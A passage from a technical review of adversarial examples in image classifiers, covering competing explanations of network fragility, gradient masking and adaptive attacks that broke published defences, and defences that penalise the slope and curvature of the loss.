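Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that training reduces a network's initial steepness only around its training data. As training went on, input gradients became smaller on the training images but larger on the test images, and the difference increased with image size. They suggest that away from its training examples, a network tends to return to its initial gradients. Continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could still add a little accuracy, but it severely damaged robustness.

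*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) suggests why training may even favour a fragile solution. It analyses ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on m examples that are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is small compared with their squared length d. At the solutions it studies, each hidden unit's weights are a weighted sum of training examples. Let u be the sum of all training examples, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other. Every unit that pushes the output up responds positively to u, and every unit that pushes it down responds negatively. An attack along this one direction therefore shifts the output the same way through both kinds of unit.

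A simplified case shows how much robustness this can lose. Take 1,000 exactly orthogonal examples with d = 3,072 and a linear classifier with the largest possible margin. Its weights are u/d, and the distance from each example to the decision boundary is

√(d/m) = √(3,072/1,000) ≈ 1.75

However, any two examples are √(2d) ≈ 78 apart, so there is room for a much more robust answer. One can build it by giving each example its own hidden unit:

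f(x) = y₁ max(0, 2x₁ · x/d − 1) + … + yₘ max(0, 2xₘ · x/d − 1)

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the class. Each unit is active near its own example and silent near the others, and no change shorter than √d/2 ≈ 28 can flip the answer. Both classifiers are perfect on the training data, but the second tolerates changes 16 times as large. Spreading the decision over all the examples makes efficient use of the weights, and it lets an attacker add up a little harm from each example.

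Photographs are far from orthogonal, since most of them share large areas of similar brightness and colour. The theorem therefore proves that gradient training can make networks fragile, but it doesn't establish how much of the fragility of real image classifiers is caused this way.

### Fragile patterns that predict the label

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) proposed that much of a network's sensitivity comes from using the data well, whereas the results so far treat it as a flaw in the function the network computes. Images contain patterns that people do not notice but that predict the label, and many are so faint that a small change can reverse them. Training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using these patterns.

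"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether the alterations that fool a network contain useful information about the classes. The researchers took an image of one class, say a dog, altered it slightly until a trained network answered "cat", and labelled the result "cat". To a person, it still looked like a dog. They then trained a new network on such images and tested it on clean, correctly labelled ones. The new network classified many of them correctly, which it could not have learned to do if the alterations had been meaningless noise.

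Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, include this result among six facts that an explanation of adversarial examples should cover, but they interpret it differently. The alteration might work by activating many of the network's useful internal features in a combination that never occurs naturally. A new network trained on the altered images could still learn something about those features. On this reading, the experiment shows that adversarial changes carry usable information, but not that faint patterns in the images cause the weakness.

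Salvatore and colleagues object that robust networks seem to do more than ignore certain patterns. In the experiments described below, the whole set of images that these networks confidently assign to a class is much less varied than for ordinary networks. This objection concerns the scope of the relabelling result and does not undermine the result.

### Features that share directions

*Superposition* means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "has fur", that the network represents as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. At most n directions in an n-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another, so any further features must overlap with others. If feature i has direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ, reading off feature j gives

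aⱼ + (the sum of aᵢ × (vⱼ · vᵢ) over all other features i)

The second term is *interference*. It stays small on natural images because few features are active at a time, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 other features each overlap feature j by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 moves the reading by 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstructed them. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature appeared in the data, because networks pack more features together when features are rarer. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, although it dipped when the network arranged features in opposite pairs. To test the reverse effect, they trained such networks on attacked inputs. These networks packed fewer features together, and the average interference in a non-robust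 example was about twice that in a robust one.

Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis could run only the second test on ResNet18, an image classifier. They used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to reconstruct each activation from a small number of features. The reconstructions were more accurate for robust models than for ordinary ones, as we would expect if robust models had less superposition. Attacked images also activated more features than clean ones. In the last block, PGD raised the number from 126 to 351. However, reconstruction error is an indirect measure of superposition, and robust training might simplify activations in other ways.

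Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a more exact test. Each input in their artificial task lists pieces of evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence in total. They could therefore recalculate the right answer after every attack, which is impossible with photographs. The network had to squeeze k classes through m dimensions. From its weights they derived the most harmful direction for moving an input from class j to class k:

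r ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

Here Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions the network uses to read out the two classes. PGD found nearly the same direction without this formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0. When the network had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial examples, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the right answer.

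Results on the same task suggest a reason why attacks transfer between networks. When features in the data occurred independently, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When all the features were strongly correlated, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred.

Results on photographs were weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output and tested whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of bystander classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. Overlap among the final class directions is therefore a weak predictor of an attack's effects in a network with enough dimensions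 for them, although features in earlier layers might still interfere.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but has not been shown to be necessary. It is not necessary in general, because FGSM also produced adversarial examples for Goodfellow's linear classifier of handwritten digits, which had no hidden layer in which to pack features.

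### How much of image space one class takes up

Salvatore and colleagues start from a different observation: an ordinary network confidently gives a label to images that look like nothing at all. They define a class's *perceptual manifold* as the set of all possible images to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start with an image of pure random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9. They then measure how many dimensions the samples fill with the *participation ratio*:

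(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

The λs are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. The ratio is D if the samples vary equally in all D directions, and 1 if they vary in only one.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for natural images of a single class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 dimensions for the network and about 20 for natural images. The pattern also held for ImageNet, where an ordinary network's samples of one class filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. For CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the number of dimensions was about the same for a string of gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom".

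Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise because the region a network classifies as "cat" extends in nearly every direction, so a photograph of a dog is bound to lie close to it. They tested two predictions of this explanation on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness.

- **Robust networks should have class regions with fewer dimensions.** They did, though even the most robust had a participation ratio of about 250, still some 25 times that of natural images.
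- **Regions with fewer dimensions should lie further from a random image.** The squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and close to zero for the highest. Two random images are 512 apart on this scale.

Only the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks produced samples that a person could recognise. For the network with 71.07% robust accuracy these included a horse, a dog and a deer, while most other samples looked like noise.

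These are correlations, and the sampling method partly produces the result. Random noise already varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If a tiny change is enough to make a network classify a noise image as a cat, the sampled "cats" will be almost as varied as the noise they came from. A participation ratio near the maximum may therefore show little more than that every starting point was close to the cat region, which is what the region's dimension is supposed to explain.

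Dimension also does not determine distance without size. Salvatore and colleagues model a class region as an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a D-dimensional space, and derive an approximate squared distance from a random image:

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. They chose radii large enough to match the estimated volume of a real network's region, and the distance then collapsed as d approached D. With a radius of 1 and all 3,072 dimensions, the same formula gives about 468, nearly as far as for a region with very few dimensions. It takes a region that is both high-dimensional and large to come near every image.

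Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give a further reason to doubt that dimension alone is enough, although they studied the dimension of the input and not of the network's class regions. Several theorems hold that adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions, whatever the classifier. One of them, by Shafahi's group, states that a randomly chosen image of a class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within a mean squared change γ, with a probability of at least

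1 − U e^(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ))

for n inputs. U is the highest density that the class's images reach anywhere. If U stayed fixed while n grew, this probability would approach 1. That requires images of a class to spread out over the space of all possible images.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of the smallest box, aligned with the main directions of variation, that holds all the images of a class. They used flips, crops and similar edits to produce at least 30,000 images per class. The volume shrank at least exponentially with n, as e^(−λn), and for photographs of vegetable seeds the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels a side to 2.91 at 96. U must then be at least e^(λn), which outweighs the other exponential because typical successful attacks have a γ of 0.0001 or less. The guaranteed probability therefore falls below zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee for these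 images.

Larger pictures were nevertheless easier to attack in their experiments. Since the theorem cannot explain this, they leave open whether the cause is geometry, the distribution of real images or the design of the networks. The pixel-copying experiment suggests that the cause is network design, at least for images that gain size without gaining detail.

### Which accounts conflict, and what they imply for smoothing

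Every adversarial example involves a steep slope somewhere, because a small change to the input has to erase the correct label's entire lead. The results on random networks and image size are therefore compatible with the feature-based accounts, since the results explain why the slopes are so steep and the accounts try to explain which directions they lie in. Training bias fits with both, because an attacker can combine many small contributions when a network spreads its decision over many examples or features.

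These explanations conflict on two points. The first is the cause of adversarial examples. Theorems about their inevitability attribute them to the data and the input space, which would make them unavoidable for any classifier, while the work on gradients and training bias attributes them to the network. The second is whether a harmful direction contains real evidence about the class or only exploits the way the network stores its features. Existing tests do not settle this second question. Adversarial examples disappeared in Stevinson's artificial task, but the task contains no faint patterns that predict the class, so the result does not show what would happen in a network that had learned some.

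| Explanation | What it predicts about smoothing |
|---|---|
| Many small slopes add up | Reducing the input gradient helps directly, and helps more on larger images. Reducing curvature alone does little for an ordinary network. |
| Training favours fragile solutions | More ordinary training will not make the network smooth. The training objective has to change, but accuracy need not suffer. |
| Networks use fragile patterns | Smoothing lowers clean accuracy because it removes useful evidence. |
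| Features share directions | Smoothing uses up capacity, so a robust network may have to be larger. |
| Class regions are too large | Smoothing helps to the extent that the network stops giving confident labels to noise. |

Simon-Gabriel's experiments partly support both the optimistic and the pessimistic predictions about accuracy. Strengthening PGD training at first reduced vulnerability sharply with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Accuracy began to drop once vulnerability had nearly stopped depending on image size. So it seems that some of an ordinary network's slope serves no purpose and the rest contributes to its accuracy.

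The predictions differ most clearly for weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small. It tends to reduce the layer bounds, so it should help if slope alone explains the sensitivity. Stevinson and colleagues expect that it can also do harm, because it pushes a network to use fewer dimensions, which forces features to overlap. In their CIFAR-10 classifiers, stronger weight decay cut the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation between class overlap and the effects of attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. That correlation measures how closely attacks follow the overlaps, and it could be high even in a network that is no easier to fool.

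## When a defence only hides the gradient

A gradient attack may fail because the network is robust, or because the gradient gives the search no useful direction even though adversarial examples remain in the ball. Researchers call the second case *gradient masking*. It is a particular risk for defences said to smooth a network, because PGD finds a flat loss around the original image in both cases.

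### A flat spot beside a cliff

Take a linear network with two labels. Let s be the average distance that the pixels have moved in their harmful directions, as a share of the budget, so that s is 0 at the original image and 1 at the worst corner of the ball. Suppose the correct label's score leads the wrong one's by

lead = 200 × (0.6 − s)

The network is right until s reaches 0.6 and wrong beyond it. Its cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−lead)).

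| s | Lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | about 10⁻⁵² |
| 0.55 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.65 | −10 | 10 |
| 1 | −80 | 80 |

The loss is flat almost all the way to 0.6 and then climbs steeply. At the original image, its slope is smaller than the smallest number the usual 32-bit format can store, so the computed gradient is exactly zero and PGD doesn't move. Random starts don't help because, in an image with 3,072 colour values, a random point in the ball typically has an s within about 0.01 of zero, which is well inside the flat region.

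Dividing both scores by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but it cuts the lead at the start to 1.2. The gradient is then large enough to use, and a single sign step reaches the worst corner.

Croce and Hein found that a published CIFAR-10 defence hid its gradient. Almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, and Auto-PGD with that loss left its accuracy at 79.67%. The full set of AutoAttack attacks reduced its accuracy to 40.22%.

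Gradients can mislead in other ways. If a defence rounds its input, the output changes in jumps, and the gradient is zero between the jumps and undefined at them. If a defence adds random noise, each gradient is correct for only one draw of the noise. If the loss surface is rugged, the gradient may lead to a small peak nearby while the loss is much higher elsewhere in the ball.

### Defensive distillation and the 2018 study

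Defensive distillation, an early defence, produced much the same flat spot as the example. The defender trains a network with its scores divided by a constant called the temperature, then trains a second network in the same way to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The defender removes the division when putting the second network into use. With a temperature of 100, this makes its scores 100 times as large as the ones it trained with, and the cross-entropy gradient tends to vanish.

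*TriShieldRAG* (2026), a paper on defences for systems that look up documents before answering, reports that Carlini and Wagner adapted their attack to distillation and found that distillation offered no robustness. It also reports that they defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial examples by optimising against the statistic each method measured.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker who knows the weights, but none offered a certificate. Seven relied on making gradients unusable, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. The two that did not mask gradients both trained on adversarial examples, and the stronger, from Mądry's group, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

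### Adapting the attack to the defence

An *adaptive* attack is one the evaluator designs after seeing the complete defence. The evaluator usually finds the part of the defence that makes the gradient unusable and replaces it with something the search can use.

For defences with jumps, Athalye and colleagues run the real defence on the forward pass but calculate the gradient through a smooth stand-in. They call this *backward pass differentiable approximation*, or BPDA. One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, turned each colour value into a row of bits, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Most small changes flip no bits, so the gradient is useless. When they replaced each step with a ramp to calculate gradients, the defence's accuracy fell from a reported 50% to 0%. A version that also used adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone. Its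 developers had trained it against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist stronger ones.

If a defence uses randomness, the evaluator averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called *expectation over transformation* (EOT). Another of the nine defences resized and padded each image at random. Its developers had said that an attack over many random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%.

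The attacks only partly succeeded against Defense-GAN, which replaces each handwritten digit with a close match from a generative network before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would pass through unchanged. The real version searches for matches imperfectly, which disrupted some of the attacks, and only 45% succeeded.

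Two years later, developers were testing nearly all new defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they selected for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and they needed no new techniques to do it. A common mistake in the developers' tests was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one.

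Another mistake was to maximise a loss that did not measure the attack's success. One of the thirteen defences, a detector with a claimed detection rate of 71.4%, rejected images whose scores shifted too much when it added noise. PGD pushes the network towards extreme confidence in the wrong label, which made its images detectable. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a change that gave the image the same scores as an ordinary picture from another class. Detection fell to 17% or less, and then to 0% when they also averaged over the noise. They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because none of their strategies would have worked on all thirteen defences.

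### Three defences that failed when retested

Three entries near the bottom of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table show how differently a defence can go wrong.

The input gradients of robust networks look somewhat like the images themselves. In *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) tried to make networks robust by training for this resemblance. In their method, JARN, a small network converts the classifier's input gradient into a picture, a second network learns to tell such pictures from real images, and the classifier learns to fool the second network. They reported 93.9% clean accuracy and 15.5% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. RobustBench lists 93.79% clean accuracy and 0.26% robust accuracy.

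The original results already gave reason for doubt. Accuracy fell from 50.0% after five steps of PGD to 27.6% after ten and 15.5% after twenty, and was still falling when the test stopped. A hundred steps of Auto-PGD on the same loss reduced it to 2.06%. JARN also adds random noise to its training images. A network trained with the noise alone still had 44.6% accuracy after five steps, so the noise may explain much of JARN's accuracy at that point.

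The theory behind JARN was also weaker than it looked. Chan and colleagues cite a theorem in which the resemblance between gradient and image sets an upper limit on robustness, but raising that limit does not make a network more robust. Nothing in the method directly keeps the gradient small.

In *Manifold Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Jin and Rinard (2020) added a random pattern of full-budget changes to each training image and subtracted the same pattern from the original, which gives two opposite corners of the ball of allowed changes. They penalised the network if its internal units switched on or off differently at the two corners, and also if its outputs differed greatly between nearby training images. They reported 70.08% robust and 90.91% clean accuracy after three hours of training on one processor, but RobustBench lists 1.35% robust and 90.84% clean accuracy.

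Random patterns are a poor guide to the worst case, as the earlier comparison with random noise showed, because a network can be stable between random corners and still be steep in the direction an attacker would choose. That explains why adversarial examples remained, but not why PGD failed to find them with 200 steps and ten restarts. It may have failed because the penalty on the units levels off for large values. A network could reduce the penalty by making its internal values larger, which might also inflate its scores, as distillation did.

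In a later version of the paper, Jin and Rinard acknowledge that their method makes a function smooth on average, while robustness concerns the worst case. Their revised network kept 36.90% accuracy under an extended AutoAttack, a strong test, but its accuracy on clean images fell 21 points to 69.95%.

The third defence, k-Winners-Take-All, makes the network discontinuous instead of smoothing it. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which values are kept, making the layer's output jump. The researchers intended these jumps to be so dense that the gradient would be useless to an attacker. They also argued that BPDA would fail, because using a smooth stand-in for every layer would accumulate too much error.

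This is the network mentioned earlier whose reported accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.50% under AutoAttack and to 7.40% under a longer Square Attack. Tramèr and colleagues tested two smaller versions and plotted the loss along a random direction. The loss stayed roughly constant, jumped and levelled off again within a 0.1% change to the input. They attacked the network without using a stand-in for its layers. At each step they averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image, which smoothed the jumps enough to show the overall slope. Accuracy fell from a claimed 13.1% to 0% for the version with ordinary training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. An adversarially trained ReLU network had kept 43.6% in Xiao's own tests, so the new function had undone the benefit of the training.

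### Small gains that disappear

Masking can also add a point or two to the robustness score of a network that really is robust, and a standard test may not detect this. Developers can add an operation called MeanSparse to a finished robust network. It replaces internal features close to their average with that average, which creates small flat regions. RobustBench lists two such networks for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100, a similar set of images with 100 classes. The adapted attack in each case was Auto-PGD with BPDA.

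| Images and underlying network | Underlying network alone | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse appeared to add between one and just over two points each time, and the adapted attack removed the whole gain. The remaining deficits are mostly too small to show that MeanSparse does harm, but there is no sign that it helps.

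Another CIFAR-10 entry added a new block to a robust network that scores 66.56% on its own. The combination scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but adversarial examples built on the original network and transferred to the new one lowered its score to 64.20%. When a defence modifies an existing network, the unmodified network is an obvious substitute for the attacker.

### Checks that expose masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspicious:

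- A gradient-free attack does better than a gradient attack. On k-Winners-Take-All, Square Attack left 20.44% accuracy, while the best of AutoAttack's gradient attacks left 32.34%.
- One step does better than many. A longer search that loses to a single step has probably got stuck.
- A very large budget does not bring accuracy to 0%. With no limit, an attacker could replace the picture of a dog with a picture of a cat.
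- Random sampling in the ball finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not increase the attack's success, although every change allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed.

Tramèr and colleagues noticed a sign of a hidden gradient in the published tests of another of the thirteen defences they examined. The attacks could not bring its accuracy on MNIST to 0% even when they could change every pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to turn every digit into the same grey square.

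Passing these checks does not prove that a defence works. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some masked defences show none of them. JARN passed the comparisons its developers made: PGD was stronger than a single-step attack, and attacks through the network's own weights were stronger than transferred ones. It would also have passed the gradient-free check, since its accuracy under Square Attack was 71.43%. The useful check for JARN was to add attack steps until its accuracy stopped falling.

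The choice of gradient-free attack matters too. Xiao's group saw no warning sign because they used transferred attacks for this comparison. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can seldom refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less under attack. Attacks that query the target directly are a better check.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

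Masking still appears in new applications, sometimes without anyone intending a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested networks that classify images from ballots. Two of them were so confident that they often gave one label a probability of exactly 1, and limited numerical precision turned their gradients into zeros. On a third network, Auto-PGD's success rate did not rise steadily as its budget grew. A modified DLR loss solved the problem. The modification was needed because the standard DLR formula needs at least three labels and these networks had only two.

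Many recent defences try to clean the image before classifying it. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and then reconstruct each picture. One model, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used gradients through the defence, but its accuracy collapsed under gradient-free attacks and BPDA. Two models that produced more realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy to adapted attacks. Against these two, the true gradients gave the best attack or close to it, as one would expect without masking. But at a budget of 16/255, BPDA sometimes did better than the true gradients, so some masking may appear at larger budgets.

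Other defences clean images with a diffusion model, which adds noise and then removes it in many steps. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, reports that standard evaluations calculated the gradients through these steps incorrectly, and that a newer tool corrects the error. The error was in the test software, so an evaluator could follow the usual procedure and still overestimate the defence. The review also reports gradient masking in some networks trained with TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, at certain settings. It reports finding no single procedure that covers deterministic defences, randomised defences, and systems that combine text and images or act as agents.

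Some defenders now deliberately distort the scores a network returns. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defence against attackers who can see these scores but not the network's weights. It alters the scores in a consistent direction, so averaging repeated queries does not cancel the distortion. The defence held up better than two earlier ones against the stronger of two adapted attacks. But an attacker might learn to correct a consistent distortion, and adversarial examples transferred from another network don't depend on the target's scores.

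## Penalising the slope and curvature of the loss

A defender can try to make a network smoother by adding the steepness of its loss to the quantity that training minimises. The simplest version needs no adversarial examples, so it can take less computation than adversarial training, which generates new ones at every training step. However, training may flatten the loss at the training images and leave it steep a short distance away.

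### From the worst case to a penalty

A robust network needs a low loss everywhere in the perturbation ball, not only at the image in the centre. The derivation of FGSM already contains an estimate of the highest loss in the ball. If g is the input gradient and curvature is negligible, then

highest loss in an L-infinity ball ≈ loss(x) + ε‖g‖₁

highest loss in an L2 ball ≈ loss(x) + ε‖g‖₂

The norm on the gradient is the *dual* of the norm that limits the attacker. The dual norm of g is the largest value of g · r over all changes r of length 1 or less, which is the most a linear loss with gradient g can rise per unit of budget. The right-hand side involves only the original image, so a defender can minimise it directly.

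Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested how well this equivalence holds in practice. Networks trained with an L1 gradient penalty closely matched those trained on L-infinity attacks, and networks trained with an L2 penalty matched those trained on L2 attacks. Even training on PGD gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, so they suggested that adversarial vulnerability depends largely on the slope of the loss. Later tests with stronger attacks have found a gap between gradient penalties and adversarial training, though it is sometimes small.

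### Differentiating through a gradient

To train with a penalty on g, one has to know how g changes with the weights. For a squared L2 penalty,

∇w ‖g‖₂² = 2 (∂g/∂w)ᵀ g

The matrix ∂g/∂w has a row for every input and a column for every weight, so for a CIFAR-10 network with a million weights it would have about three billion entries. Software never builds this matrix. It computes g with one backward pass, treats that computation as an extension of the network, and runs a second backward pass through the extended network to get the penalty's gradient with respect to the weights.

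Drucker and LeCun introduced this method in 1992 as "double backpropagation" to make networks more accurate on new data. Adversarial examples were not yet a concern. *Curvature-Driven Smoothing in Backpropagation Neural Networks* (1992) also proposed an error measure that included the derivatives of the network's function.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested double backpropagation as a defence. Double backpropagation slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training with FGSM roughly tripled it. On small greyscale images of digits and letters, the penalised networks resisted FGSM examples transferred from other networks but seemed vulnerable to FGSM examples computed from their own gradients.

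For stronger attacks, Ross and Doshi-Velez stopped reporting accuracy, because the altered digits often looked like the digit the attacker was aiming for. Instead, they asked 11 people to choose the most plausible label for altered MNIST digits. People chose the attacker's target for 16.4% of the digits altered to fool a penalised network, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary one. This suggests that attackers had to make more meaningful changes to fool the penalised network, but it doesn't measure that network's accuracy under a strong attack with a fixed budget.

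A penalty on the gradient of the loss also has a loophole. With two labels, let m be the correct label's lead over the wrong one and p its probability. Then

∇x loss = −(1 − p) ∇x m

Training can shrink the left-hand side by making the lead less steep or by raising p. At p = 0.9999, the loss gradient is one ten-thousandth of the lead's gradient, however steep the lead is. This is the same flat spot that defensive distillation produced.

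A *Jacobian penalty* closes the loophole if it acts on the raw scores. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (Seck, Loosli and Canu, 2019) penalises the sum of the L1 norms of the gradients of all the outputs, both on the original images and on adversarial examples made from them. Calculating this exactly takes a backward pass for each label, which is manageable for the ten labels of CIFAR-10 but not for the 1,000 of ImageNet. Like the simpler penalty, the Jacobian penalty controls the slope only at the points where it is calculated.

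### Why the slope at one point is not enough

Suppose an attacker can move an image a distance of 0.03 in the worst direction. If the loss has a slope of 5 and no curvature, it rises by 5 × 0.03 = 0.15. If it has a slope of 0 and a curvature of 2,000, it rises by ½ × 2,000 × 0.03² = 0.9. A slope penalty would be zero in the second case, although the loss rises six times as much.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out how slope and curvature together limit the distance to the nearest mistake. With two labels, the network is wrong once the loss passes log 2, or about 0.69. Let c be the amount by which the loss can still rise before that happens, and ν the largest curvature in any direction. If the loss is quadratic, the L2 distance to the nearest mistake is at least

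(‖g‖₂/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1)

The distance is exactly this if the gradient points in the direction of largest curvature. For an image that starts with a loss near zero, the formula and its limits at zero slope and zero curvature give these values:

| Slope | Curvature | Distance to the nearest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.024 |
| 0 | 2,000 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.139 |

In the first case, removing the curvature makes the network nearly six times as hard to fool, while removing the whole slope barely helps. Robust networks are also close to the aligned case. On CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between the gradient and the direction of largest curvature was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

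### Curvature regularisation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that this fine-tuning also greatly reduced curvature, so a single-step attack became nearly as effective as one with many steps. With perturbations of up to 4/255, the original network had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. The fine-tuned network had 61.0% and 56.9%.

Low curvature might have been a side effect of robustness rather than a cause. To find out, they trained for low curvature directly, without minimising the loss on adversarial examples, and called the method CURE. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 × 3,072 second derivatives, too many to calculate at every step. But the product of that matrix H with a single direction z needs only two gradients:

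Hz ≈ (∇x loss(x + hz) − ∇x loss(x)) / h

The step h must not be too small. The scores of a ReLU network are made of linear pieces joined at kinks, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and a tiny step would usually miss the kinks. A larger step measures how much the gradient changes across the kinks.

Averaging over random directions would penalise curvature in all of them equally. Only a few directions have high curvature, however, and the gradient tends to lie close to them. CURE therefore uses the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1, as z, and adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

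‖∇x loss(x + hz) − ∇x loss(x)‖₂²

The penalty takes two backward passes, compared with about ten for a strong attack during adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied it for 20 epochs to networks that had already been trained normally. Under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, a ResNet-18 kept 36.3% accuracy and a larger WideResNet-28×10 kept 41.4%. Their adversarially trained comparison networks kept 43.7% and 45.8%. Lower curvature therefore produced most of the robustness that adversarial training did.

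They didn't test the parts of the penalty separately. The one variation they report, pointing z along the gradient instead of its sign, gave almost identical results. They also tracked curvature over 100 random directions per image, and it fell during training even though the penalty acted on only one direction.

The robustness held up fairly well under further attacks. Increasing PGD to 100 steps lowered the larger network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack lowered it to 44.5%. RobustBench lists CURE at 38.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. The leaderboard labels the network a ResNet-18, but its clean accuracy of 83.11% matches the paper's 83.1% for the WideResNet, not the 81.2% for the ResNet-18.

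### Local linearity regularisation

CURE compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at one nearby point. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, instead search the ball for the point where a straight-line prediction of the loss is most wrong. They define the largest departure from the linear approximation as

γ(ε, x) = the largest value of |loss(x + r) − loss(x) − r · ∇x loss(x)| over all r with ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε

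Adding and subtracting the linear term shows that, for every r in the ball,

|loss(x + r) − loss(x)| ≤ |r · ∇x loss(x)| + γ(ε, x)

Unlike the first-order estimate, this inequality holds exactly. If both terms on the right are small, no change within the ball can raise the loss much. In practice, a few gradient steps only estimate γ, so the true value may be larger and a trained network has no guarantee of robustness.

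Their training objective, local linearity regularisation or LLR, penalises both terms:

loss(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|r* · ∇x loss(x)|

where r* is the change at which the linear prediction fails most, and λ and μ set the strength of each penalty.

The idea came from a failure of adversarial training with short attacks. When Qin and colleagues trained on attacks with one or two steps, γ was around 10, and a strong attack reduced accuracy to 0%. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and accuracy under attack was about 46%. Training with too few steps had made the loss too rugged for short attacks to search effectively. Penalising γ directly largely prevented this. With two search steps and no slope term, LLR kept 44.50% accuracy under the strong attack, but with one step it kept only 1.60%. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) later used a similar penalty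 to stabilise fast adversarial training.

A second ablation removed the slope term from the full method. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell from 51.13% to 49.38%. On ImageNet it fell from 47.00% to 41.30%, so the slope term mattered more there.

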